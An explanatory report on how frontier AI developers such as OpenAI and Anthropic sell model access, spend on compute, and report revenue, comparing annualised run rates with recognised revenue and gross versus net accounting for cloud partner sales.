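# How fast revenue must grow to pay for frontier AI developers' compute, and what annualised run rates leave out

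## What do frontier AI developers sell, and why do they spend so much on compute?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The largest in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. They sell access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest to study because Google and Meta do not publish separate accounts for their AI laboratories.

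A developer's largest expense is usually compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both ordered compute years ahead because they expect sales to keep growing fast. This raises the questions of what their announced sales figures measure, how far their costs exceed their income, and how fast sales must grow to pay for the compute already on order.

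### Subscriptions, metered access and sales through the cloud

Individuals mostly pay by the month. Anthropic's Claude Pro plan, for example, costs $20 a month, according to the investment site inter.capital. OpenAI has the most users, around one billion according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the money and hardware behind AI.

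Businesses mostly pay by use. Their software sends requests straight to the model, and the developer charges for each token, a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, says Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million tokens that the customer sends and $25 per million that the model writes. A programmer who submits 100,000 tokens of code and gets 10,000 back pays 75 cents. The same request to Anthropic's Fable 5 costs $1.50. AI agents make many requests as they work through the steps of a task, so a single job can use far more tokens than a chat.

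Metered sales of this sort brought in $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or about 80%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026), which draws on the company's prospectus. (A company files an S-1 with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public.) Metered revenue can grow very quickly because customers can use more without signing a new contract. It can also fall quickly, since many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than its revenue in the second quarter alone.

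Sales can rise even as tokens get cheaper. Rolfes cites July figures from Vercel, a web-development company that passes Claude on to its own customers. The average price per token fell 13.6%, but volume rose 59%, so spending rose 37%. These figures cover one company in one month, and usage may not always grow enough to offset price cuts.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell the developers' models on their cloud platforms. A business that already buys other services from one of them can add Claude or an OpenAI model to the same bill. The cloud company runs the model in its data centres and shares the proceeds with the developer.

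### Research, training and inference

Inference means running a finished model to answer customers' requests. It is the part of the compute bill that rises and falls with sales, because every request uses chip time. Training produces the model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large amount of data. Research covers everything before that, including smaller trial runs, synthetic data, methods that fail and models that are never released.

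AI developers spend much more on compute for research than for final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares, final runs took about 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending. Three companies make a small sample, and the estimates rest on assumed chip prices and guesses about how efficiently the chips ran. Still, the usual figure for the cost of training a model evidently leaves out most of what the developer spent on developing it.

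Why spend so much on experiments? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the process simply: researchers think of ideas and write code to test them, and compute runs the tests. He borrows an equation from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

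Under that equation, a developer that doubles its research compute without hiring anyone speeds up its progress by about 37%. That figure depends on exponents that one modeller chose. But as long as extra compute speeds up progress by anything close to that much, a company racing its rivals has good reason to want more of it.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and training. For Anthropic, it estimates from press reports that 2025 compute spending was about $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference. So about half or more of each company's compute went on work that no customer was yet paying for. Sales have to cover the cost of developing future models as well as running current ones.

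### Who owns the chips

News reports often conflate the developers' bills with cloud companies' capital spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. They rent it, mostly from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

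Capital spending on AI and developers' spending on compute differ greatly in size. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic's own capital spending in the first half was only $482 million, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Adding a cloud company's spending on a data centre to the rent a developer pays for it counts the same chips twice.

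The leading developers also use less of the world's AI compute than their fame suggests. Epoch AI measures compute in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the peak speed of a given set of chips. Its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are uncertain, especially DeepMind's, which ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million. That range is wide because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers.

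The world's total AI compute is also uncertain. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running yet. If chips come into use one quarter after sale, about 16 million were running. OpenAI then had roughly 11% of the world's working AI compute, OpenAI and Anthropic together 18%, and all five developers 38%. If the delay is two quarters, the working total falls to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half. Epoch AI summarises the shares as 10–15% for OpenAI, 15–20% for OpenAI and Anthropic together, and probably under half for the five.

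Those shares are a year old and have very likely risen. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If both growth rates continued, two developers that started with 20% of the total would hold about 80% within five years, in an illustration by Epoch AI. For now, developers can expand by taking a larger share of the compute that others build. Later, they would need the whole industry to build faster, and their customers would have to fund more of it.

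### Why the orders come before the sales

A developer that wants capacity in 2028 has to ask for it well before it knows what it will sell that year, because finding a site, securing the power and putting up the building take much longer than installing the chips. CoreWeave needed about three months to install chips in a finished building in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic's contracts cover capacity that starts in 2026 and 2027, with terms of one to 20 years, and further capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

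Competition leads developers to order compute even earlier. Anthropic warned investors that its main suppliers build rival AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs". A developer that orders too little may have to turn customers away or train a weaker model than its competitors do. The owner of a data centre pays for most of the equipment at the start and recovers the money over years, so it could lose money if demand is weak. A long contract moves some of that risk to the tenant.

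Developers therefore make compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease capacity in future years. According to Tully, about 70% of Anthropic's infrastructure contracts by value are non-cancellable, so the company must pay for those contracts whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic had commitments of well over $500 billion by October 2026, and it told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

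### Investors, lenders and suppliers

Until sales cover their spending, AI developers need outside money, which at first came from private investors who paid cash for a share of the company. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger and Kidd, 2025) found that by September 2025 OpenAI had raised about $62 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and xAI, now SpaceXAI, $22 billion. Developers do not always receive the full sum when they announce it. When OpenAI announced $40 billion in March 2025, it received $10 billion and expected the rest by the end of the year.

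Heninger and Kidd doubted that this could last. If the trend continued, the three companies would have absorbed more than 60% of all US venture capital by mid-2027, and they had already begun to borrow and to approach sovereign wealth funds, the investment funds of national governments. Anthropic, at least, has since found plenty of money. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, and by October it had raised $141 billion in total and still held most of it. On October 26 it filed to sell shares to the public for the first time (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's buildout that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that stops frontier compute from growing.

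Suppliers also lend to developers. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each invested in Anthropic, rent computers to it, buy its models and compete with it. A cloud company can get back some of the money it invests in a developer as rent. This makes the developer's funding look more independent of its suppliers than it is, and means trouble at one company would affect the others.

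### The accounting terms, in one example

Suppose a small developer sells $1 million of access in January, and its monthly sales rise by the same amount each month to reach $3 million in December. In January it starts a five-year contract to rent chips for $20 million a year. Staff and other running costs come to $14 million, of which it pays $4 million in shares instead of cash. In December a customer pays $1 million in advance for service next year. The company also owes money on convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. As its shares become more valuable during the year, the value of the notes rises by $30 million, which the company must record as a loss under accounting rules. For simplicity, it pays no interest or tax.

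| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue | Sales that the company may record for the year because it has delivered the service | $24 million |
| Run rate | Recent sales scaled up to a full year, here December's multiplied by 12 | $36 million |
| Operating loss | Running costs minus revenue, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments | $34 million − $24 million = $10 million |
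| Net loss | The loss after every item, including charges that use no cash | $10 million + $30 million = $40 million |
| Cash burn | Cash used up beyond what the business takes in | $10 million − $4 million − $1 million = $5 million |
| Compute commitment | Future payments under the chip contract | $80 million for the four years left |

The customer's advance payment reduces this year's cash burn but adds nothing to this year's revenue, because the company has not yet provided the service. The pay in shares is a cost to the owners, whose stakes shrink, but it doesn't add to cash burn.

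In real accounts, profit and cash flow can differ even more. Anthropic recorded a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly all of it because its convertible notes had risen in value, while its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash. Headlines report run rates. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) lists run rates of over $40 billion for OpenAI in August 2026 and a reported $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July.

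When the invented company began its chip contract, its run rate was $12 million and its annual rent was $20 million. Sales then grew enough that by December the run rate was well above the rent, though the year's recognised revenue was still less than the year's costs. If sales had stayed at January's level, the company would have taken in $12 million and owed $20 million in rent, with four more years of rent to come.

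## How does an annualised run rate differ from the revenue a company records?

The small company in the accounting example finished its year with a run rate of $36 million and recognised revenue of $24 million, and both figures were correct. The run rate was higher because it was December's sales multiplied by 12, and sales had risen all year.

The difference hardly matters for a company that grows by a few per cent a year, but a frontier developer's run rate is often about twice the revenue it records. According to Dong Jing (董静), *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg reporting, OpenAI forecast in October 2026 that it would recognise about $35 billion of revenue for the year and end the year with a run rate of $70 billion or more.

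### How Anthropic and OpenAI calculate their run rates

Anthropic treats its two kinds of sales separately:

run rate = 13 × (pay-per-use sales in the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews reported this formula in May 2026, citing an unnamed source, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog. Anthropic later gave a matching definition in its S-1, which Ehsan (2026) describes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* as 28 days of consumption fees times 13, plus monthly subscription fees times 12.

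Suppose customers who pay by use spend $5 billion in 28 days and subscriptions bring in $1.25 billion a month. The run rate is then $65 billion plus $15 billion, or $80 billion.

A 28-day window always contains four weekends, which makes run rates easier to compare when many customers are businesses that do less work on Saturdays and Sundays. Calendar months also vary in length, so a company with constant daily sales would see a run rate based on them fall by nearly 10% from January to February.

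OpenAI multiplies its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, as The Information reported in March 2026. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026), a summary of an earlier report, gives the multiplier as 12. Twelve four-week periods cover only 48 weeks, so using 12 would reduce a run rate of $25 billion to about $23 billion. According to the same summary, OpenAI's best recent week would have annualised to about $30 billion, so the choice of window could change the headline figure by a fifth without any change in sales.

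Anthropic and OpenAI calculate their run rates similarly, but the figures are not directly comparable because the companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) includes a similar caution where it compares Anthropic's figure with OpenAI's $40 billion.

### Who decides what counts

Companies record revenue under detailed rules, which in the US are the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and auditors check the yearly total. No accounting standard sets how to calculate a run rate, or ARR, as OnlyCFO's *The "ARR" Guide for an AI World* points out. ARR used to mean annual *recurring* revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions that customers had agreed to keep paying. Many AI companies now use it for annual *run-rate* revenue, which can include sales that never recur.

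The older measure worked well enough because software companies sold in similar ways. Fortune (2025) reports that customers usually paid a fixed yearly price per user and added users over time. Companies distinguished ARR from both recognised revenue and the value of signed contracts that had not yet started. Typically 80% to 90% of that signed value became ARR, so investors could predict ARR from it. Pay-per-use AI sales have no comparable history on which to base predictions.

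A run rate can also seem to contradict other accurate figures. Infinity Compliance cites a March 2026 Reuters report on a court filing that put Anthropic's lifetime revenue at more than $5 billion. Anthropic's run rate at the end of February was $19 billion, which The Information put at about 14 times the figure a year earlier. A company growing steadily at that rate earns nearly three-quarters of its lifetime revenue in the most recent six months, so one would expect its total past sales to be much less than $19 billion.

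The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not prescribe a formula either, but it has set out what companies should explain. Its guidance in the Federal Register (2020) covers measures that companies define for themselves, such as daily active users or sales per square foot, when they appear in the part of a filing where managers discuss the results. The SEC generally expects a company to:

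- define the measure clearly and show how it calculates it;
- state why the measure is useful to investors;
- state how managers use it to run the business.

A company should also consider whether investors need to know about any estimates behind the figure. If it changes its method, it should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affects new and earlier figures. It may need to recalculate the earlier ones. The SEC also reminds companies to keep effective internal controls so that such figures are consistent and accurate. Deloitte's *Certain Financial or Operating Metrics*, a guide for companies that file with the SEC, adds that not all investors will know how a company uses a measure, so the company's explanation should be informative.

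The guidance covers only how companies explain their run rates, so two companies could follow it in full and still publish figures that can't be compared. It applies to regulatory filings, whereas most of OpenAI's run rates have reached the public through unnamed sources. The $40 billion figure of August 2026 came from an internal message by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman.

Willison argued in a May 2026 post that Anthropic's run rates are very probably honest, because the company published them while announcing investments, and lying to those investors would be securities fraud. But honest figures can still fall short of accounting standards. In Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is reporting on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit". Anthropic has since published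 full accounts alongside its run rate, but according to Ehsan, it states in the filing that the run rate does not replace GAAP revenue, is not a forecast and has not been independently verified.

### The size of the gap under steady growth

The gap between the two measures depends mainly on how fast sales are growing. Let g be the yearly growth factor, so that g = 3 means tripling, and let R be the pace of sales at the end of the year, in dollars per year. If growth is steady, the pace at the start of the year was R/g, and after a fraction t of the year it was

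(R/g) × g^t.

The year's revenue is the area under that curve from t = 0 to t = 1. Integrating gives

past year's revenue = R × (g − 1) / (g × ln g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If growth continues at the same rate, the next year starts at pace R instead of R/g, so every day's sales are g times those of the same day a year earlier:

next year's revenue = R × (g − 1) / ln g.

| Yearly growth factor | Past year's revenue as a multiple of the exit run rate | Next year's revenue as a multiple, if growth continues |
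|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 2× | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 3× | 0.61 | 1.82 |
| 4× | 0.54 | 2.16 |
| 10× | 0.39 | 3.91 |

A company that has tripled its sales over the past year and reports an exit run rate of $10 billion therefore took in about $6.1 billion in that year. If it triples them again, it will take in about $18.2 billion over the next one. The run rate is higher than the past year's revenue and, if growth continues, lower than the next year's, and both gaps widen as g increases. The last column depends on growth that has not happened yet. If sales stop growing on 1 January, next year's revenue will equal the run rate, and if they fall, it will be lower.

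The ratio of revenue to run rate depends on when in the year sales grow, too. The invented company's monthly sales also tripled from January to December, but its revenue was 0.67 of its run rate rather than 0.61. Its sales rose by $180,000 each month, which is a much larger percentage rise in February than in December, and early growth leaves more months at the higher level. Comparing real revenue with the formula therefore roughly indicates when in the year the growth came.

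A run rate based on a 28-day average reflects the pace of sales about two weeks before the window's last day. If revenue is growing 4× a year, the run rate is about 5% lower than the pace on that last day. At 9× it is about 8% lower.

### How well the formula fits 2025

Anthropic's run rate grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $9 billion at the end. If that ninefold growth was steady, the formula gives revenue of 0.40 times the exit run rate, or $3.6 billion, and correcting for the 28-day window raises this to $4.0 billion. Anthropic recognised about $4.6 billion, according to Dong's summary of documents that Bloomberg saw. That was about half the exit run rate and roughly 15% more than the corrected estimate.

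The quarterly figures show where the extra revenue came from. Rolfes gives Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2025 as $787 million, and Ehsan gives $1.382 billion for the third. Damodaran (2026) says in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* that revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of the first half of 2025, which implies revenue of nearly $0.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Subtracting these three quarters from the 2025 total leaves about $2.1 billion for the fourth.

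| Quarter of 2025 | Steady ninefold growth | Anthropic's recognised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0.36 billion | about $0.4 billion (derived) |
| Second | $0.63 billion | $0.79 billion |
| Third | $1.09 billion | $1.38 billion |
| Fourth | $1.88 billion | about $2.1 billion (derived) |

If revenue grows ninefold a year at a steady rate, each quarter's revenue is 1.73 times the previous quarter's. Anthropic's revenue roughly doubled in the second quarter, then grew by a factor of 1.76 in the third and about 1.5 in the fourth. Because growth was fastest in the spring, the company collected the higher sales for many months. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives a run rate of $4 billion for July 2025, when steady growth would have produced a little over $3 billion. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's growth slowed after that month, from a rate of 10× a year to 7×.

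OpenAI's growth in 2025 was closer to steady. Its run rate rose from about $6 billion at the start of the year, by Morningstar's figure, to $21.4 billion at the end, according to *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap* (Muppidi, 2026). The formula gives $12.1 billion of revenue, or $12.7 billion with the correction for the window. Press reports put OpenAI's recognised revenue for the year at about $13 billion. The difference is too small to draw any conclusion about timing from, because raising the rough starting figure to $6.5 billion would remove it.

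For 2026, by contrast, OpenAI forecast less revenue than the formula gives. Steady growth in its run rate from $21.4 billion to $70 billion would bring in about $41 billion, but the company expected about $35 billion. This is partly because it expected so much of the growth late in the year. Its run rate was about $40 billion in August and about $50 billion in early October, so reaching $70 billion by the end of December would take a rise of 40% in under three months. But even with growth following those reported figures, revenue for the year would be about $39 billion. The remaining $4 billion difference could be because OpenAI's revenue forecast was cautious, its December target was ambitious, or the run rates it shared came from unusually good weeks.

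### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Enough of Anthropic's 2026 figures are available to compare its annualised run rate with its recorded revenue through most of the year. Fortune (2026) reported first-quarter revenue, Willison collected Anthropic's statements about its run rate, and Ehsan gives the later figures from the amended S-1. The $71 billion figure for the end of September is Ehsan's calculation.

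| Date or period | Measure | Amount | As a yearly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Recognised revenue | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion |
| Early April | Run rate | above $30 billion | above $30 billion |
| May | Run rate | above $47 billion | above $47 billion |
| April to June | Recognised revenue | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion |
| End of July | Run rate | above $65 billion | above $65 billion |
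| July to September | Recognised revenue | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion |
| 30 September | Run rate | about $71 billion | about $71 billion |
| 31 October | Run rate | about $81 billion | about $81 billion |

The $65 billion reported in August and the $17 billion reported in November reflect similar rates of revenue. The August figure is annualised, while the November figure covers three months, and four such quarters make $68 billion.

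Quarterly revenue reflects the average pace of sales over three months, so it can still look strong after growth has slowed. Third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than second-quarter revenue, a rate that would increase sales 4.6-fold if it continued for four quarters. But most of that increase came from growth between the spring and July, and sales grew slowly during most of the third quarter itself. A run rate of $65 billion corresponds to about $5.5 billion of sales in July. Subtracting this from the quarter's $16.96 billion leaves about $11.4 billion for August and September together, which is a yearly pace of $68 billion and only about 5% above July's.

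Anthropic's run rate rose by roughly 14% a month from May to the end of July, but growth then slowed substantially. If growth had continued at that pace, the quarter's revenue would have been about $18.7 billion, nearly $2 billion more than the company recorded.

The figures support slow growth over August and September together, but not much about either month alone. If the run rate on 30 September was $71 billion, September's sales were about $5.8 billion. That leaves $5.6 billion for August, a yearly pace of $66 billion. On this reading, sales hardly grew in August, then rose by about 8% in September and 14% in October. But the source for July gave the run rate only as *above* $65 billion. If July's run rate was $67 billion, just 3% higher, August's pace comes out at $64 billion and sales fell that month. The two measures may also cover slightly different things, since a run rate can include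 fees that Anthropic never records as revenue.

October's rise of $10 billion is similarly hard to interpret. Mowshowitz had expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and mentions claims that usage is seasonally lower in the third. The rise could be that pickup or a single unusually good month. Anthropic warns investors that growth in its run rate will slow, perhaps sharply.

### A growth rate from mismatched figures

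Comparing a run rate with a past year's revenue can give a misleading growth rate. In April 2026, a Semafor article put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $21 billion and its current run rate at about $25 billion. It divided the run rate by the 2025 revenue and reported an implied slowdown to 19% growth in 2026, after revenue had tripled in 2025.

The $21 billion was almost certainly a run rate as well. It matches the $21.4 billion that Muppidi reports as OpenAI's *annualised* revenue at the end of 2025, and is far above the roughly $13 billion the company recognised for the year. The $25 billion was the run rate for February, so Semafor presented about two months' growth as a year's growth. Muppidi calculates that growth as 17%, and a company that grew by 17% every two months would multiply its sales by about 2.5 in a year.

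Using a February run rate as a forecast for all of 2026 was a separate mistake, because it assumes no growth after February. Even on that assumption, OpenAI would take in nearly $25 billion in 2026, almost double the $13 billion of revenue it recognised for 2025. The article also described projections of more than $30 billion as 43% growth, but they would be growth of about 130% over the 2025 figure.

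OpenAI expected recognised revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, 2.7 times its 2025 figure. Comparing recognised revenue for both years therefore gives growth of about 170%, rather than 19%. Semafor's article argued that slow growth should not trouble investors much, but OpenAI's growth had not collapsed.

A comparison is sound when both figures are of the same kind and the time between them is known. Comparing December's run rate with the previous December's gives a year's growth, and so does comparing one full year's recognised revenue with the previous year's. The two growth rates can differ because growth that accelerates late in the year appears first in December's run rate and only later in yearly revenue.

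### Why a correct run rate can still mislead

The formula under steady growth assumes that the latest four weeks are typical. Anthropic multiplies revenue from those weeks by 13, which also multiplies any unusual spending. Willison cites an Axios story in which an AI consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to limit its employees' use. Recognised revenue would include that bill once, but multiplying it by 12 adds $6 billion to a run rate. Anthropic's run rate was about $47 billion at the time, so one customer's mistake could have made up an eighth of it. The story comes from an anonymous source, and the client presumably set some limits afterwards.

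Anthropic tells investors that holidays can also make its run rate swing. The exit run rate is especially sensitive to this because the 28 days before 31 December include Christmas, when many offices close. A rise from December to January may only reflect people returning to work.

The multiplication also assumes that customers will stay. Under the older meaning of ARR, contracts gave some reason to expect this. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, which customers can often reduce at short notice. Damodaran estimates that the five largest customers provide 25% of revenue, and figures from Sacra, which tracks private companies, work out to 21% for the third quarter of 2026. At 21%, five customers would account for about $17 billion of an $81 billion run rate. But Anthropic's customer base has broadened quickly. Ehsan reports that the number of customers paying at least $100,000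 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, so the loss of an ordinary customer matters less than it did.

Discounts and credits can also make run rate differ from recognised revenue. Recognised revenue is what a company expects to keep, so accountants deduct refunds and price reductions. If a company gives a new customer $1 million of free credits and values their use at list price, its run rate rises although the customer has paid nothing. The size of this effect depends on what each developer counts as a fee. Anthropic discloses that its run rate can include amounts from customers it later finds to have broken its usage policies.

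Some run rates also include signed contracts that have not yet produced revenue. Dong notes that some companies calculate "annualised revenue" by adding up the value of their contracts for the next 12 months. If a customer commits to spend $120 million over the next year but uses nothing in the first month, this method counts the full $120 million, even though the customer may delay or cancel the spending. Anthropic's formula and recognised revenue both count nothing until use begins.

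### Damodaran's criticism and the case for run rates

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, objects to the attention that run rates receive. In his October 2026 valuation of Anthropic, he calls them "buzzy metrics" and connects them with the difference between *pricing* a company and *valuing* it. Pricing a company means judging what other investors will pay, often by applying a multiple to a popular figure. Valuing it means estimating the cash it will produce, which requires assumptions about growth, profit margins, investment and risk. A run rate helps only with the growth assumption, by giving it a starting point.

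He was blunter in remarks that Dong reports from Bloomberg, comparing the focus on ARR to studying a kindergarten child's report card. He didn't much mind which accounting convention each company used, as long as it was consistent and gave investors as much clarity as possible. He complained that arguments about the details of ARR distract from the larger question of how much the companies must sell to cover their spending and support valuations of more than $1 trillion.

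The journalist Peers has also complained about the measure, writing in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* that the sooner Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares the better, because investors would then get proper accounts instead of monthly or annualised figures.

These are good reasons not to rely on run rates alone, but weaker reasons to ignore them, because the usual alternative, last year's revenue, is badly out of date for a company growing this fast. Parekh, in *AI: Diving into OpenAI vs Anthropic financial growth metrics*, quotes the argument that annualised figures may be justified for these two companies because of their "meteoric revenue spikes". Anthropic's figures support this. Its run rate at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, about twice the $4.6 billion in revenue it had recognised that year. It then recognised $33.2 billion in the first nine months of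 2026. Both earlier figures were far too low as guides to 2026 revenue, but the run rate was closer.

Run rates also give early warning. You and Bye follow them because each quarter of continued or slowing growth is evidence about where AI is heading. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, the run rates for July and September showed a slowdown that the quarter's 47% revenue growth partly hid.

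A run rate is not a forecast. Estimating the next 12 months' revenue from $81 billion requires a growth factor, and the choice of factor matters more than the starting figure. Steady growth of 1.2× over the year gives about $89 billion, and 4× gives about $175 billion. Projections from recognised revenue also depend heavily on the growth assumed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) projected about $82 billion for the next year by carrying the third quarter's slowdown forward, whereas every growth rate it had measured from the S-1 gave $193 billion or more.

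Anthropic now publishes quarterly accounts, so readers no longer have to choose between a recent run rate and revenue that may be a year old. It filed its third-quarter results on 2 November 2026 and its October run rate eight days later. The quarter's revenue multiplied by four reflects the pace of sales around mid-August. The run rate is about 19% higher and reflects the pace nine weeks later, around mid-October.

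## Why can two developers count the same sale differently?

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell developers' models and keep part of the price. Depending on its role in the sale, a developer may record the customer's whole payment as revenue (gross reporting) or only its own share (net reporting). Anthropic reports these sales gross, and OpenAI reports at least some of them net. By September 2026, the choice of method made a difference of about $20 billion to OpenAI's run rate.

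### The test for principal and agent

Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue, a company that provides a good or service itself is a principal and records the full price, while one that arranges for another company to provide it is an agent and records only a fee. For example, a shop that buys shoes and resells them is normally a principal, but a website that passes orders to a shoemaker for a commission is normally an agent, even if the customer pays the website.

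The test is whether the company controls the service before the customer receives it, meaning that it can direct how the service is used and obtain most of the benefit. Control is hard to judge for a model's answer, which doesn't exist until the customer asks for it. The standard therefore gives three signs that a company has control:

- it is mainly responsible for delivering what the customer was promised;
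- it bears the risk of stock that does not sell, which for AI could mean paying for idle chips;
- it can set the price.

No single sign determines the result, and a company applies the test separately to each kind of sale. So OpenAI can record the full price of a ChatGPT subscription but only its share of a sale through Microsoft.

Sales through a cloud company are difficult to classify because the developer makes the model, while the cloud company runs it and bills the customer. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, the accounting professor Francine McKenna says the classification depends on who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivery. She says two companies with the same business model can classify their sales differently because their contracts and their arguments to the SEC differ.

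Anthropic considers itself the principal, or main provider, because it sets the price and is responsible for the service. It treats Amazon, Google and Microsoft as distribution channels. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal when a customer buys through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and regards net revenue as the more accurate figure. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) and *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026).

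### One $100 sale, recorded both ways

The counting method changes reported revenue more when the partner keeps a larger share of each sale. Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude sales in 2025. Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, estimates that OpenAI's partner keeps about 80 cents of each dollar, leaving OpenAI with about 20.

Suppose a customer spends $100 through each arrangement. In the first, the developer pays $50 to run the model. In the second, the partner pays for the chips out of its $80, and the developer has $10 of other costs. The $50 and $10 are invented.

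| | Partner keeps $16, gross | Partner keeps $16, net | Partner keeps $80, gross | Partner keeps $80, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 | $100 | $20 |
| Partner's cut, listed as a cost | $16 | – | $80 | – |
| Developer's other costs | $50 | $50 | $10 | $10 |
| Profit | $34 | $34 | $10 | $10 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 34% | 40% | 10% | 50% |

Gross reporting raises revenue by 19% in the first arrangement and makes it five times as large in the second. It doesn't change the profit in dollars or the cash available to pay for compute, so the profit margin is lower.

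Gross margin, which deducts only the direct costs of providing the service, can by contrast be higher under gross reporting. Anthropic counts the partners' cut as a sales and marketing cost, so gross margin doesn't deduct it. In the first arrangement, gross margin is 50% under gross reporting and 40% under net reporting.

Gross and net revenue grow at the same rate if partner sales remain a constant share of the total and the partner's cut does not change. Otherwise they differ. If a developer's direct sales stay at $100 from one year to the next while its partner sales rise from nothing to $100, gross revenue doubles. If the partner keeps 80% of the sales it makes, net revenue rises by only 20%.

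### How much Anthropic sells through its partners

Amazon and Google handled about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales in 2025, or 47% of its revenue, up from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. These figures come from a draft prospectus that Reuters obtained and that Long Yue (龙玥, 2026) summarises in Chinese in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million for distribution, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. In the first half of 2026, 48% of revenue, or about $7.8 billion, came through cloud marketplaces, according to the public filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

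Net reporting would have reduced Anthropic's 2025 revenue by nearly 8%, from $4.59 billion to $4.23 billion. A person familiar with the company's finances similarly told Axios that switching to net reporting would lower its revenue by about 6–10%.

Reporting partner sales net would hardly change Anthropic's growth either. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*) and grew 11.9-fold in 2025. If the partners took the same cut in both years, net revenue grew 11.6-fold, even though partner sales rose from a third of revenue to almost half.

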